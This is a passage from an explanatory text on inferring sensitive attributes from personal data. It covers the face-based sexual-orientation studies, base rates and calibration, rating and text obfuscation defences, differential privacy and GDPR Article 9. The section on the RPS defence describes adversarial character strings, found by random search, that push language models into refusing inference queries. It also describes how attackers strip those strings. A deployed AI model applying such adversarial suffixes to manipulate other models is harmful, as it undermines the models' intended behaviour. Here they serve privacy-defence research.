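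The two groups being compared can also come from different sources. *A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019), a master's thesis, repeated the work on sexual orientation with new photographs. All the photographs of straight people came from one general dating site. That site had too few gay people, so Leuner added photographs from one site for gay men and another for gay women. These two sites supplied about nine in ten of the photographs of gay people he downloaded. If the sites compress or crop photographs differently, a model could score well just by detecting which site a photograph came from. Leuner could have tested for this by scoring the model only on photographs from the general site, where he had found about 17,000 photographs of gay men and women.

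The thesis also describes splitting photographs at random between training and testing, without keeping each person's photographs together, so some people may appear in both sets. The playlist study avoided this problem by keeping all of a user's playlists in the same fold.

### Whether half the test cases had the attribute

Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, object that about half the dating-site images showed gay people, compared with perhaps 4% of the population. They do the same calculation as in the earlier base-rate table, and add that even a model that identifies every gay person must classify about 96% of straight people correctly for half the people it labels gay to be gay.

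Kosinski and Wang respond with an example of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, and a model with an AUC of 0.91. The first three columns below are theirs. The last column applies the same thresholds to a population in which 4% of men are gay.

| Men flagged | Gay men among them | Precision | Precision if 4% are gay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90% | 83% |
| 30 | 23 | 77% | 65% |
| 100 | 47 | 47% | 33% |

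The model is therefore quite precise about the few men it ranks highest, even at the lower base rate. But an observer would need five photographs of each man to reach this AUC, and the precision in the top row is very uncertain because it depends on a single straight man.

When the model in this example flags 30 of the 1,000 men, it wrongly flags 7 and misses 47 gay men. With those 54 errors, it is right for 94.6% of the men, while calling everyone straight would be right for 93%. Critics said that calling everyone straight would beat the model, which they described as right for 91%. Kosinski and Wang concede the point, but they didn't need to, because the 91% is an AUC, not the share of men classified correctly.

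### Whether near-explicit items gave the answer away

When the clues are Likes or words, the auditor can delete the explicit ones and refit the model, as described earlier for the Likes study. In the face study, near-explicit Likes helped determine whom the researchers tested. To show that the model worked beyond the dating site, Wang and Kosinski tested it on about 900 white men from Facebook. Gelman and colleagues point out that these men had said they were looking for a male partner and had also liked at least two pages such as "I love being gay".

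Men who announce their orientation this openly may also choose photographs that signal it. The Facebook test is therefore good evidence that the model works for outspoken men on a second site, but it gives little evidence that the model works for men who have told nobody. An auditor can measure the effect of openness by grouping labelled people by how openly they state the attribute and reporting the AUC for each group.

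### Whether the model works elsewhere

Researchers should test a model on people from another platform, country or year without retraining it. Kosinski did this thoroughly in his study of political orientation. The table shows the AUC for each combination of training and test data.

| Tested on | Trained on US dating site | Trained on Canadian dating site | Trained on UK dating site | Trained on US Facebook |
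|---|---|---|---|---|
| US dating site | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Canadian dating site | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| UK dating site | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| US Facebook | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

The AUC averages about 0.72 when the training and test data come from the same source and about 0.67 (Kosinski gives 0.68) when they come from different sources, which is still well above chance. The Facebook users joined the study between 2007 and 2012, and the dating site supplied its data in 2017, so the comparison also spans several years.

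A replication that trains new models doesn't test whether the original model works on new data. Leuner trained new models on his photographs instead of applying Wang and Kosinski's. His results show that photographs on other sites also contain clues to sexual orientation, but not that the same clues work everywhere. From one photograph, his version of their main model reached an AUC of 0.68 for men and 0.77 for women. The original did better for men than for women, so the strength of the clues seems to depend on the sample.

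### Whether the probabilities are calibrated

When a calibrated model gives people a 30% chance of having an attribute, about 30% of them have it. The AUC doesn't measure calibration, because halving every probability would leave the AUC unchanged.

A model trained on balanced data overstates the probability of a trait that is rare in the population being studied. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of gay and straight people gives someone an 80% chance of being gay, or odds of 4 to 1. The starting odds were even, so the clues have a likelihood ratio of 4. In a population where 4% of people are gay, the starting odds are 1 to 24. Multiplying them by 4 gives odds of 4 to 24, or a probability of about 14%.

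Gelman and colleagues accept training on a balanced sample if the researchers adjust for the base rate afterwards. The adjustment assumes that each clue is as common among gay people, and among straight people, as it was in the training data. To check, the auditor takes people from the target population whose attribute is known, groups them by predicted probability, and counts how many in each group have the attribute. Of 200 people with a predicted probability of about 14%, roughly 28 should have it.

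Turning even calibrated probabilities into yes-or-no answers is misleading, because people at 49% and 51% get opposite labels. Gelman and colleagues recommend adding a third answer, "unsure".

### What the face model detected

The loudest dispute was about why the model worked. Wang and Kosinski's paper claimed "strong support" for the prenatal hormone theory, as quoted in The Conversation's *Gay identifying AI tells us more about stereotypes*. The theory holds that hormone levels in the womb affect both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. Few people can change the shape of their jaw, so the paper's best evidence was that the outline of the face alone gave an AUC of 0.75 for men and 0.63 for women.

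In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell offer a simpler explanation, that gay and straight people present themselves differently in photographs. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions. Lesbians wore eyeshadow much less often than straight women, and gay men and women wore glasses more often than their straight counterparts. Among men under 31, those attracted only to women were 75% more likely to have a beard, moustache or goatee than those attracted to men, but the difference disappeared among men in their forties. Fashion would explain that pattern more easily than a hormonal cause would.

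Given one lesbian and one straight woman, a rule based only on eyeshadow picked the lesbian 63% of the time. Seven questions about make-up, hair, glasses and outdoor work raised this to 70%, almost the same as the face model's 71% from one photograph. The essay gives no comparable figure for men, whom the face model classified more accurately than women. Similar scores don't prove that the face model used the same clues.

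Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suspect that camera angle explains the differences in face shape. A photograph taken from below enlarges the chin and shrinks the forehead, and they think straight men take more selfies this way. Kosinski and Wang reply that VGG-Face ignores such passing features because it is designed to recognise a person in any pose. But the researcher Tom White found that its output still contains some of this information, enough to separate happy from neutral expressions 92% of the time and to pick out faces turned to the right without a mistake in 576 images.

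Leuner tested some of these explanations. Head angle was not correlated with orientation in his data, although he had already discarded photographs with a large tilt or turn. His models still worked for men when he balanced the groups for facial hair or for glasses. But when he shrank each photograph to 25 coloured squares, which removed every feature of the face, he still got an AUC of 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women. His model based on face shape scored 0.62 and 0.72. Part of the result from the coloured squares could come from differences between the websites.

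In *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, Dawei Wang (2022) masked dating-site photographs until only a thin border of background remained, and a model could still predict orientation better than chance. A model given only the average brightness of each of the three colour channels also beat chance. Self-presentation and properties of the photographs therefore explain at least part of the original result, and nobody has shown how much face shape adds.

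Kosinski and Wang now write that their study "is not about sexual orientation or its origins". They mainly argue that why the prediction works makes little difference to the privacy threat. Even if grooming alone revealed people's orientation, they would still be exposed, because many grooming choices are unconscious and hiding them could mean changing how one lives. Dawei Wang agrees about the danger and warns that people can't protect themselves by masking or blurring their photographs.

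An observer can exploit a correlation without understanding it, but the correlation has to hold for the people under threat. All these studies measured it among people who had stated their orientation, mostly to attract a partner. Someone who hides their orientation may pose and dress differently. The cause of the correlation also affects how long the threat will last, because a model that relies on beards and glasses will get worse as fashions change, while one that relies on bone structure would not.

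### The experiments on human "gaydar"

Psychologists had already argued about whether people can see sexual orientation in a face, an ability popularly called "gaydar". In *Inferences About Sexual Orientation*, Cox, Devine and colleagues (2016) ran five experiments in which participants judged whether fictional people were gay or straight. To create each fictional person, the researchers paired a real photograph of a gay or straight person with a statement that either fit a stereotype or was neutral.

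Participants guessed sexual orientation from the faces better than chance, but the photographs of gay people were also of higher quality. When the researchers compared only photographs of equal quality, participants did no better than chance. The stereotyped statements, by contrast, strongly affected their judgements.

Rule, Johnson and Freeman (2016), in *Evidence for the Absence of Stimulus Quality Differences*, replied that the problem was limited to Cox's photographs. They had people rate the quality of 13 sets of photographs from their own earlier research. Eight sets showed no significant difference, and in four of the other five, the straight people's photographs were rated better. This answers the objection about photo quality well, but it doesn't rule out other differences in how people present themselves. Some of their studies also used photographs taken under identical laboratory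 conditions. However, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite other research in which judges did no better than chance with such photographs, so the question remains open.

Cox also raised the base-rate problem in *Debunking the 'gaydar' myth* (The Conversation, 2017). Participants in such experiments are typically right about 60% of the time when half the faces belong to gay people. If five people in a group of 100 were gay, participants would correctly flag three and wrongly flag 38, so 93% of their flags would be wrong. Cox calls the earlier conclusion a mathematical error, but the 60% and 93% figures can both be true. A flag does provide some information, but it raises the chance that someone is gay only from 5% to about 7%, which makes it almost useless for judging an individual.

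The last experiment tested how belief in gaydar affects stereotyping. The researchers told one group of participants that science had shown gaydar to be real, told another that it was just another name for stereotyping, and told a third nothing about it. Compared with the third group, those told it was real stereotyped more, and those told it was stereotyping did so less. Exaggerated claims about prediction can therefore do harm even if nobody builds the model.

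### Conceptual overfitting

A model can pass all five checks and still predict something other than what its name suggests. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) call this conceptual overfitting in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*. It means forcing a complex trait to fit data that represent it poorly, or have nothing to do with it, because those data are convenient. They argue against the belief that AI can infer "everything from everything", which leads some privacy scholars to give up on data categories altogether.

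Testing on held-out data reveals ordinary overfitting but not this kind, because the held-out data have the same crude labels as the training data. Engelmann and Nissenbaum find the problem at three stages.

Developers collect whatever data they can easily get. Engelmann and Nissenbaum compare them to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because he can see there. For instance, to predict political orientation, a team collects every Like and friend count from users who state a party, without first explaining why any of these should be related to politics.

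The next stage is creating the ground truth, the labels a model learns from. Annotators may have to assign each face to one of a few racial categories, and a majority vote then hides their disagreements. In one study, researchers paid online workers to fill in a depression questionnaire, labelled them depressed or healthy from their scores, and predicted those labels from the colours in their social media photographs. To diagnose depression, a clinician would also interview the patient and consider their medical history.

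Some projects base one inference on another, which Engelmann and Nissenbaum call proxy hopping. For example, a model infers from a phone's motion sensor that someone is walking, then infers from the walking what they feel. If each step is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, both steps are right only 64% of the time.

When evaluating a model, developers treat high accuracy as proof that it works. Nobody can say what score is high enough, and the cut-off that turns a probability into a label is often arbitrary. Developers also tend to choose their own test data. Engelmann and Nissenbaum contrast these practices with AlphaFold, the Nobel Prize-winning model that predicts protein structures. It learned from structures that more than 50,000 biologists had contributed since 1971, and it built on a mature theory of what was being measured.

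This is a persuasive argument against claims to have discovered what someone *is*. A colour pattern that predicts a questionnaire score doesn't diagnose depression, and a face that resembles those of men seeking men on a dating site doesn't reveal the nature of anyone's sexuality. The argument is also useful in practice, because a vague label may mean something different elsewhere. Kosinski notes that a self-described liberal in Mississippi might count as a conservative in Massachusetts. An auditor should therefore write down what a label is supposed to measure before testing the model on it.

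It is much less reassuring about privacy. A police force that hunts gay men does not need a theory of sexuality, because whether a man looks for men on a dating site is close to what it wants to know. An insurer could reject applicants whose photographs suggest a high questionnaire score, without caring whether a doctor would agree. The cut-off is also not arbitrary for someone who uses the predictions. If a mailing costs one euro and brings in twenty when the prediction is correct, it is profitable to write to everyone whose probability is above 5%.

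Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that inference still threatens privacy and want rules based on more than the type of data. Their argument shows that a label can be too crude to count as knowledge, but it can still be used against people if it is more accurate than chance.

### The harm of right and wrong inferences

Correctly inferring a sensitive attribute takes away a person's control over who knows it. Leuner notes that at least eight countries punish homosexuality or homosexual acts with death, and that lesbians in South Africa face "corrective" rape. Someone wrongly labelled gay is exposed to the same treatment.

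A wrong inference may also be hard to correct. If a model wrongly labels someone as Muslim, they can contest the label only by discussing their religion, which they may have wanted to keep private. If a company never tells people what it has inferred, they can't contest it at all.

An uncertain inference can be more dangerous than a known fact. Cox describes an experiment in which participants could give electric shocks to a man in another room, knowing only that he was gay or only that he liked shopping. Participants who were prejudiced but wanted to hide it mostly spared him if they knew he was gay. They gave him very strong shocks if they knew only that he liked shopping, because they could deny having thought he was gay. Someone who acts on a model's score could use the same excuse.

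Making a model more accurate reduces the number of people it mislabels but can increase the number it exposes. In Kosinski and Wang's example, flagging 30 men exposes 23 gay men and mislabels 7 straight ones, while flagging 100 exposes 47 and mislabels 53. A perfect model would expose all 70 gay men and mislabel nobody. An auditor should therefore report both numbers at each threshold, since a single accuracy score doesn't show how many people would be harmed in each way.

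## Reducing the leak and testing again

When an audit finds a serious leak, the data holder can alter the data, limit what a release reveals about each person, or withhold the data. Each defence needs a second test, which should assume that the attacker has a full description of the defence, because people who want the information can learn about it and adapt. Such an attacker applies the defence to data from people whose attribute is known, trains a new model on the altered data, and tries that model on other people who use the same defence. The altered data may still contain the information even if the old model can no longer infer it.

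### Adding ratings to hide gender

BlurMe, Weinsberg and colleagues' method for hiding a user's gender from a film service, adds ratings typical of the other gender. It fits a logistic regression to users whose gender is known and ranks the films by their weights. It might then give a man with 100 ratings ten more, for the films that most strongly indicate a female user, using each film's average rating. In the original test, adding 10% more ratings cut the classifier's accuracy from 80.2% to 2.5%.

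That result goes too far. Strucks and colleagues point out that, with only two possible answers, a classifier that is wrong 97.5% of the time reveals the gender once someone reverses its answers. An attacker who retrained the classifier on altered profiles would get this reversal automatically. A successful defence would bring the AUC to 0.5, where reversing the answers would not help.

Strucks and colleagues also found that the ratings BlurMe adds are easy to spot. The film *Persuasion* had about ten times as many ratings after BlurMe as before. Their own version, BlurM(or)e, stops adding ratings to a film once its total has doubled, and deletes a similar number of ratings from users who have at least 200. The table shows how accurate a classifier trained on unaltered profiles was in their reproduction.

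| Extra ratings | BlurMe | BlurMe, attacker rescales ratings to 0–1 | BlurM(or)e |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 81% | 76% |
| 1% | 54% | 78% | 64% |
| 5% | 15% | 74% | 36% |
| 10% | 2% | 70% | 19% |

BlurM(or)e is harder to notice, but an attacker who knows about it can reverse the classifier's predictions, turning 19% accuracy into 81%, which is better than the classifier did with no defence. In the middle column, dividing every rating by five before training, a routine step, raises the accuracy after BlurMe from 2% to 70%. Guessing that every user is a man would be about as accurate, but the size of the change shows how much the headline result depends on one attacker's settings.

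Adding 10% extra ratings appeared to improve recommendations. The typical error in predicted stars fell from 0.877 to 0.839 with BlurMe and 0.847 with BlurM(or)e. Strucks and colleagues suggest that users with few ratings benefit from fuller profiles. But if the test ratings include invented ones, the error would fall simply because the invented ratings are film averages, which are easy to predict. An auditor should therefore measure the error on genuine ratings only.

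The benefit of such methods also depends on how much the data reveal before they are applied. *Making Alice Appear Like Bob* (2024) reports that gender was already hard to infer from one music-listening dataset, but easier to infer from MovieLens, where each defence had a larger effect.

### Adversarial noise

BlurMe needs the user's gender as input to hide it. *AttriGuard* (Jia and Gong, 2018) describes a defence that doesn't need the true value of the attribute. Software on the user's side trains its own classifier on people who disclose the attribute. For each possible value, it then finds the smallest set of changes to the user's ratings that would make the classifier predict that value. Security researchers call this technique an evasion attack, and here it protects the user.

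The software then picks one of these sets at random. Suppose there are two cities, and the goal is for the classifier to predict each half the time. The classifier already predicts Boston from a user's real ratings, and six changes would make it predict Denver. If the user accepts three changes on average, the software picks the Denver version half the time. If the user accepts only 1.5, it picks Denver a quarter of the time. Because the software aims for a mixture of answers instead of the wrong answer, the classifier makes no consistent error that an attacker could reverse.

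Jia and Gong tested AttriGuard on 16,238 people who had rated apps on Google Play, by trying to infer which of 25 cities each person had lived in. Always guessing the most common city was right 10% of the time. Without AttriGuard, a neural network was right 39% of the time and a random forest 44%. After AttriGuard made an average of three or four changes per user, several attacks did worse than always guessing the most common city.

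They also tried attackers who knew about the defence. One ran AttriGuard on its own training data and retrained the neural network on the result, but did hardly better than the ordinary network. Another rebuilt the table of ratings from 500 broad patterns of taste before training, to smooth out odd entries. This attack was only 27% accurate without the defence. Its accuracy fell more slowly than that of the other attacks as the number of changes grew, but it too approached 10%. Even when attacker and defender trained on data from entirely different people, four changes kept the neural network's accuracy below 15%.

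This is much better evidence than BlurMe's, but the average user had rated only 23 apps, so four changes amount to about one for every six ratings. When Jia and Gong set each defence to reduce the attacker's accuracy to about 10%, AttriGuard harmed recommendations less than BlurMe and the other methods they compared. They acknowledge that someone may find a better way to detect the noise. They also tested only a single release, and an attacker who watches a profile change over months could learn more.

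A company can instead build the defence into its recommendation model. Such a model usually stores an embedding for each user, a list of numbers that summarises the user's taste and can reveal gender or politics to anyone who obtains it. In *RAID*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025) change the training to move the embeddings of different groups, such as men and women, towards the same distribution. If the distributions were identical, no classifier could do better than guessing, even after retraining. In practice they only get closer, so the auditor still has to retrain an attacker on the new embeddings. Feng and colleagues argue that repairing a model after training lowers recommendation quality more, because the repair can't use the original ratings. Their method protects the embeddings, but the company still holds the ratings and can predict gender from those.

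### Rewriting text

Text is harder to alter without losing its point. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, propose two defences. The first, TRACE, rewrites the text in up to five rounds:

1. A language model guesses the attribute and explains its reasoning step by step.
2. A second model identifies the words that received the most weight in its own calculations.
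3. A third step passes both lists to a rewriting model, which makes those parts more general.

On synthetic comments, TRACE cut the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 71% to between 27% and 28%, depending on which model rewrote them. On a second synthetic collection, accuracy fell from 71% to between 34% and 41%. TRACE did not always beat an earlier rewriting method by Staab and colleagues. When GPT-4o rewrote the first collection, the earlier method cut GPT-4o's accuracy slightly further, to 26%.

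TRACE worked best on details that a writer can simply leave out. In a test with Llama 2, accuracy fell from 74% to 7% for location and from 84% to 15% for place of birth, but only from 51% to 41% for income. Counting only the first guess also flatters the defence. After TRACE, GPT-3.5's first guess was right 27% of the time, but the right answer was among its first three guesses 56% of the time. (Three guesses always cover an attribute with two or three possible answers, such as gender.)

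In one example, TRACE hid the writer's gender but also removed the subject of his comment. The man, from Montreal, had written fondly about Bond films and Sean Connery, and called himself a "bloke". TRACE turned him into "a person in a city" who liked "those famous movies and the classics", and the model then guessed that the writer was a woman. A language model still scored the rewritten texts between 81% and 87% for keeping their meaning and reading well, so an auditor should have people read a sample too.

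The second defence, RPS, leaves the text unchanged and adds a string of characters to the end. A random search picks characters that make a particular model likely to begin its answer with "I" and then continue with "cannot" or "apologize". Yan and colleagues also tested RPS against attackers who suspected a trick.

| Correct guesses | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 54% | 57% |
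| RPS, unaware attacker | 2% | 0% |
| RPS, attacker cuts off the last 8 to 64 characters | 27% | 1% |
| RPS, attacker has GPT-4o remove odd-looking text | 24% | 34% |

The defence leaves all the clues in the text, and a simple cleaning step recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Yan and colleagues still call the defence robust because accuracy stayed well below its original level. When a model refuses, its user can still guess at random and be right about 14% of the time. The search also needs access to a model's internal probabilities, so Yan and colleagues couldn't run it on GPT-4o or Google's Gemini, and an attacker could use either. RPS may discourage bulk profiling with certain open models, but it shouldn't count as protection for someone in danger.

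The researchers also tested both defences on real Reddit posts, where TRACE cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 79% to 30%. Every percentage they report for these posts is a multiple of one seventieth, which suggests the test covered only about 70 attributes.

### Whether people can protect their own text

To rewrite a text by hand, people have to notice what it reveals. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 American adults four short synthetic comments each. Every comment let a language model infer one of eight attributes, and participants rated how likely a model was to infer each attribute. They identified the revealed attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best with location and relationship status, and worst with occupation. Only 8% were right about all four comments.

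The researchers then told participants which attribute the comment revealed and asked them to hide it. Only 28% of their rewrites worked. One comment read "folks respected me driving them around more", which suggested the writer drove a taxi. A participant rewrote this so that people took the writer more seriously "when I gave them rides", which still suggested the same job. ChatGPT, given the same information, succeeded half the time. Rescriber, a tool designed to remove explicit personal details, succeeded at most 24% of the time on the comments where it found anything to remove.

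In a sample of 124 rewrites, participants mostly rephrased the comment, which was the least successful strategy. Making a detail more general, leaving it out or making it ambiguous worked more often. One participant hid Munich by replacing a palace's name with "the local ghost story spot" and an executed monarch with an executed man. ChatGPT's rewrite used "a famous palace" and kept the monarch, and the model still inferred Munich.

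Outside a study, nobody tells writers which attribute they are about to reveal, so their success rate is probably lower than 28%. But the comments in the study weren't the participants' own, and people may take more care over their own secrets. A warning to "avoid personal details" is still a very weak defence for a company to rely on.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy approaches the problem from the other end. Instead of hiding a particular attribute, it limits how much any one person's record can affect what a data holder publishes. Benthall and Cummings (2024), in *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, give the standard definition. Let X and X′ be any two databases that differ in one person's record. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

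Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ

δ is a tiny allowance for failure, often zero. When it is zero, e^ε is the highest likelihood ratio any output can give an observer trying to tell X from X′. Suppose the observer already knows every other record and believes there is a 4% chance that this person's record contains the attribute.

| ε | Most that the odds can grow (e^ε) | Highest probability after the release |
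|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 4.4% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 10% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.2% |
| 16 | 8.9 million times | 99.9997% |

At ε = 16 the bound holds but rules out practically nothing. The actual leak may be much smaller than this worst-case bound, but the definition doesn't guarantee that, so it has to be tested. The theory doesn't specify which value of ε to choose. According to Benthall and Cummings, early theorists suggested values such as 0.1 or 0.01, while practitioners now prefer 1 to 8.

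The usual way to meet the definition is to add random noise. Suppose a film service publishes how many subscribers have rated a film. One person can change this count by at most 1. The service adds noise from a Laplace distribution, whose probability density peaks at zero and falls by a factor of e for every 1/ε further out. Changing the true count by 1 then changes the probability of any published figure by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 1, the published count is off by one person on average, in either direction, and with ε = 0.1, by ten people. Each further statistic about the same people weakens the guarantee, because the values of ε add up.

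In 2009, Frank McSherry and Ilya Mironov showed that this could work for film recommendations. They split leading methods from the Netflix contest into two stages. The first learns averages and correlations between films from all subscribers' ratings, with noise added. The second combines the noisy correlations with one subscriber's ratings to recommend films to that person. The results were still more accurate than those of Cinematch, the system Netflix used, and came with a meaningful privacy guarantee.

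A differential privacy guarantee covers every possible database, so testing can't prove it, but testing can expose a faulty program. The auditor runs the program many times with an invented record in the data and many times without it, then checks whether any result is more than e^ε times as common in one set of runs as in the other. OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography* lists published attacks that exploit how computers round the random noise added to results.

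### Smoking, cancer and film ratings

McSherry and Mironov's second stage uses a person's own ratings, which the noise in the first stage does not hide. Anyone who has those ratings can use the same noisy correlations to predict that person's religion instead of their favourite film.

The standard example is a study of smoking and lung cancer. Suppose it covers 2,000 smokers, of whom 300 develop lung cancer, and 8,000 non-smokers, of whom 80 do. An insurer that knows Bob smokes but knows nothing about the effects of smoking would put his risk at the overall average of 3.8%. After the study, the insurer would put it at 15%. If Bob was one of the 2,000, removing him would change the 15% by less than 0.05 percentage points, and adding noise with ε = 1 would change it by about as much. The study can therefore satisfy a strict version of differential privacy and still nearly quadruple the insurer's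 estimate of Bob's risk, whether or not he took part.

In the retest, the auditor should check the guarantee, then build an attribute classifier from the protected release and score it on people whose records were never in it. If the release is accurate enough to be useful, the classifier will often do nearly as well as before.

Local differential privacy, in which people add noise to their own records before anyone else sees them, does limit such predictions. If the noise covers the whole record with ε = 1, the noisy record can multiply the odds of any attribute by at most about 2.7, even for an observer who has trained a model on everyone else. This requires a lot of noise, because any two people's records must become hard to tell apart. Jia and Gong applied a local method to each rating separately, and it needed far more noise than AttriGuard to reduce the attacker's accuracy by the same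 amount.

### Why no release can rule out every inference

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a stricter goal, that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a database that they couldn't have learned without it. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor later proved that no useful database can meet this goal if there is no limit on what else observers may know.

For example, an observer knows that Ada is 5 cm shorter than the average woman in her country, but doesn't know the average. When a statistics office publishes an average of 165 cm, the observer learns that Ada is 160 cm tall, even if her own measurements aren't in the database.

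The general proof works for any secret. A release is useful only if readers learn something from it that they couldn't have predicted. That unpredictable part can serve as a key to encrypt Ada's secret, and the observer's auxiliary information is the encrypted message. The message alone reveals nothing, but the observer can decrypt it using the release. Adding noise doesn't prevent this, because someone can choose a key that readers can still recover from any noisy answer accurate enough to be useful.

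The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every observer. It doesn't mean that every release harms someone, because few observers hold a message that only next year's statistics will decode. Dwork and Naor reasoned that since Ada loses as much whether or not her record is included, a data holder can at least promise that *including* it will make little difference. Differential privacy is that promise, and it suits the setting its inventors had in mind. Dwork and Smith (2009) recall in *Differential Privacy for Statistics* that they were thinking of a trusted holder of a statistical database, such as a census bureau.

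### The dispute over population-level inference

Researchers disagree about whether the insurer's better estimate violates Bob's privacy. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, including Dwork and Naor, say it does not. They were answering critics who had predicted people's ethnicity from their names and neighbourhoods. They argue that such a prediction isn't about the individual, because it changes when she moves to another neighbourhood. They accuse the critics of confusing learning that smoking causes cancer with learning the medical details of patients in the study. McSherry had defended the same distinction in a 2016 blog post responding to reports of "inference attacks" on machine-learning models.

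Their strongest argument is that the alternative would forbid too much. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains that comparing an observer's beliefs before and after a release counts all new knowledge as a violation, including the knowledge that smoking causes cancer. Tschantz, Datta and Sen make the difference precise in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*. Differential privacy concerns what would happen to the output if someone changed Bob's record and left everything else alone. The stricter definitions concern what the output would reveal about Bob's record, including anything it reveals through other people who resemble him. They say a rule of the second kind "prevents most things, good and bad".

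Researchers in inferential privacy, which measures how far a release changes an observer's beliefs about a person, reply that the person is still exposed. Arpita Ghosh and Robert Kleinberg showed that differential privacy limits this change when people's records are independent, but can allow a much larger one when the records are correlated. Suppose ten people share a house, and any infection one of them catches always spreads to the rest. The number who are ill is then either 0 or 10. Adding noise with an average size of one person satisfies the definition with ε = 1, but anyone who sees a published figure of 9 can tell that all ten are ill. Benthall and Cummings cite related work on "relational" and "group" privacy, which holds that one person's data can expose others who share their characteristics.

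The two sides are answering different questions. Bun and colleagues are right that the smoking study did not wrong Bob by including his record, and that banning such studies would be a disaster. In Scientific American's *Privacy by the Numbers*, Dwork describes the promise to people who let others use their data as "you incur no additional risk". That is nearly true when ε is small, but it covers only the risk added by taking part, not the risk of living in a world where the model exists. A gay man whom a model has identified from his film ratings is no better off because his own record wasn't used in training. The prediction would also change if he had rated different films, but he can't realistically go back and do that.

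A data holder that advertises differential privacy should therefore report both the ε it guarantees to contributors and how accurately the release can be used to predict attributes of people whose data it doesn't include.

### Keeping data back

The data industry claims that personal data are easy to anonymise, which *Inference Control* compares to the tobacco industry's denials that smoking causes lung cancer. The safest choice is often not to publish detailed histories of behaviour because, as Netflix found, a publisher cannot take back a file that strangers have downloaded.

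A compromise is to let approved researchers work with the data on the holder's own system. The holder can make them sign a contract against identifying anyone, log what they do, and check results before they leave the system. This slows research and shuts out people who can't get approval, including some who would have found the flaws. Netflix's promises to the FTC about future releases and the European rules on Google's search data both rely on such contracts. These contracts deter companies with a reputation to lose more than they deter a dishonest employee.

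Even a system that answers only with totals can leak personal information. If one query shows that 41 people in an office rated a film, and another shows that 40 did when the newest employee is left out, the newest employee rated it. To retest such a system, the auditor should act as an approved user, plant a few invented records, and try to recover them through permitted queries. Adding noise to the answers and limiting how many are given make the records harder to recover.

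Some services could avoid collecting the data. A common type of recommender predicts a rating by multiplying a list of numbers for the user by a matching list for the film. *How to Profile Privacy-Conscious Users in Recommender Systems* (2018) describes a protocol that lets users learn their own list and predict their own ratings without revealing either to the company. *Privacy Tradeoffs in Predictive Analytics* describes one in which users send some information, but in a form designed so that no method of inferring the private attribute can beat a random guess. Both protocols need the company's cooperation, and a company that sells advertising has a reason to refuse.

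Deleting a person's old records helps because long histories reveal much more than short ones, as Lermen and colleagues found with film discussions. But deletion doesn't remove copies that others have made, patterns that a model has already learned, or what the person's friends disclose. The auditor should rerun the attack on the remaining data, using both the existing model and a new one.

These access limits don't restrain a company like Target, which made its predictions from its own records. The table shows which defence works against which route, assuming the attacker knows which defence is in use.

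| Defence | Matching a record to a person | Predicting from the person's own data | Predicting from friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlurMe | Little, since most true ratings remain | No, the attacker reverses the answers | No |
| AttriGuard | Little, for the same reason | Yes in tests so far, for a single release | No |
| Equalised embeddings (RAID) | Not designed for it | Only against someone who sees the embeddings but not the ratings | No |
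| Rewriting text (TRACE) | Partly, if it removes distinctive details | Partly, best for places | No |
| Refusal string (RPS) | No | Weakly, and only for some models | No |
| Differential privacy for published statistics | Yes, with a small ε | No | No |
| Local differential privacy on whole records | Yes, with a small ε | Yes, but with heavy loss of accuracy | No |
| Limited access | Yes, against outsiders | Yes, against outsiders | Only if friends' data are restricted too |
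| Deletion | Yes, if no copies exist | Yes, for the deleted part | Only if friends delete theirs |

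## Choosing a rule for inferred information

After the tests, someone has to decide what to do with the data, and the law may already determine part of that decision. In an invented example, a streaming service with two million subscribers wants to sell their viewing histories to an advertising research company. Each record lists the titles a subscriber watched and the dates, with a random number in place of the subscriber's name.

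Suppose an auditor found that eight titles with approximate dates single out 95% of the records. The auditor also trained a classifier on volunteers to predict who is gay, an attribute with a base rate of 4%. If a buyer used the classifier to flag 1% of the subscribers, 40% of the flags would be correct. The buyer would have a list of 8,000 gay people and 12,000 wrongly labelled as gay, even though the file has no column for a sensitive attribute.

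### Article 9 and the spouse's name

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the processing of listed sensitive types of personal data, with ten exceptions, including the person's explicit consent. The list covers data "revealing" ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, and data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. It also covers genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. Processing means almost anything a company can do with data, including storing and selling it.

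The Court of Justice of the European Union decided in August 2022, in case C-184/20, whether Article 9 covers data that reveal such facts only indirectly. The director of a publicly funded environmental body in Lithuania had not filed a declaration of his private interests. If he had, the national ethics commission would have published much of it online, including the name of his spouse, cohabitee or partner. He objected that this would invade his privacy and that of the people he had to name. A court in Vilnius asked the Court of Justice whether publishing such a name was processing sensitive data, even though the form had no field for sexual orientation.

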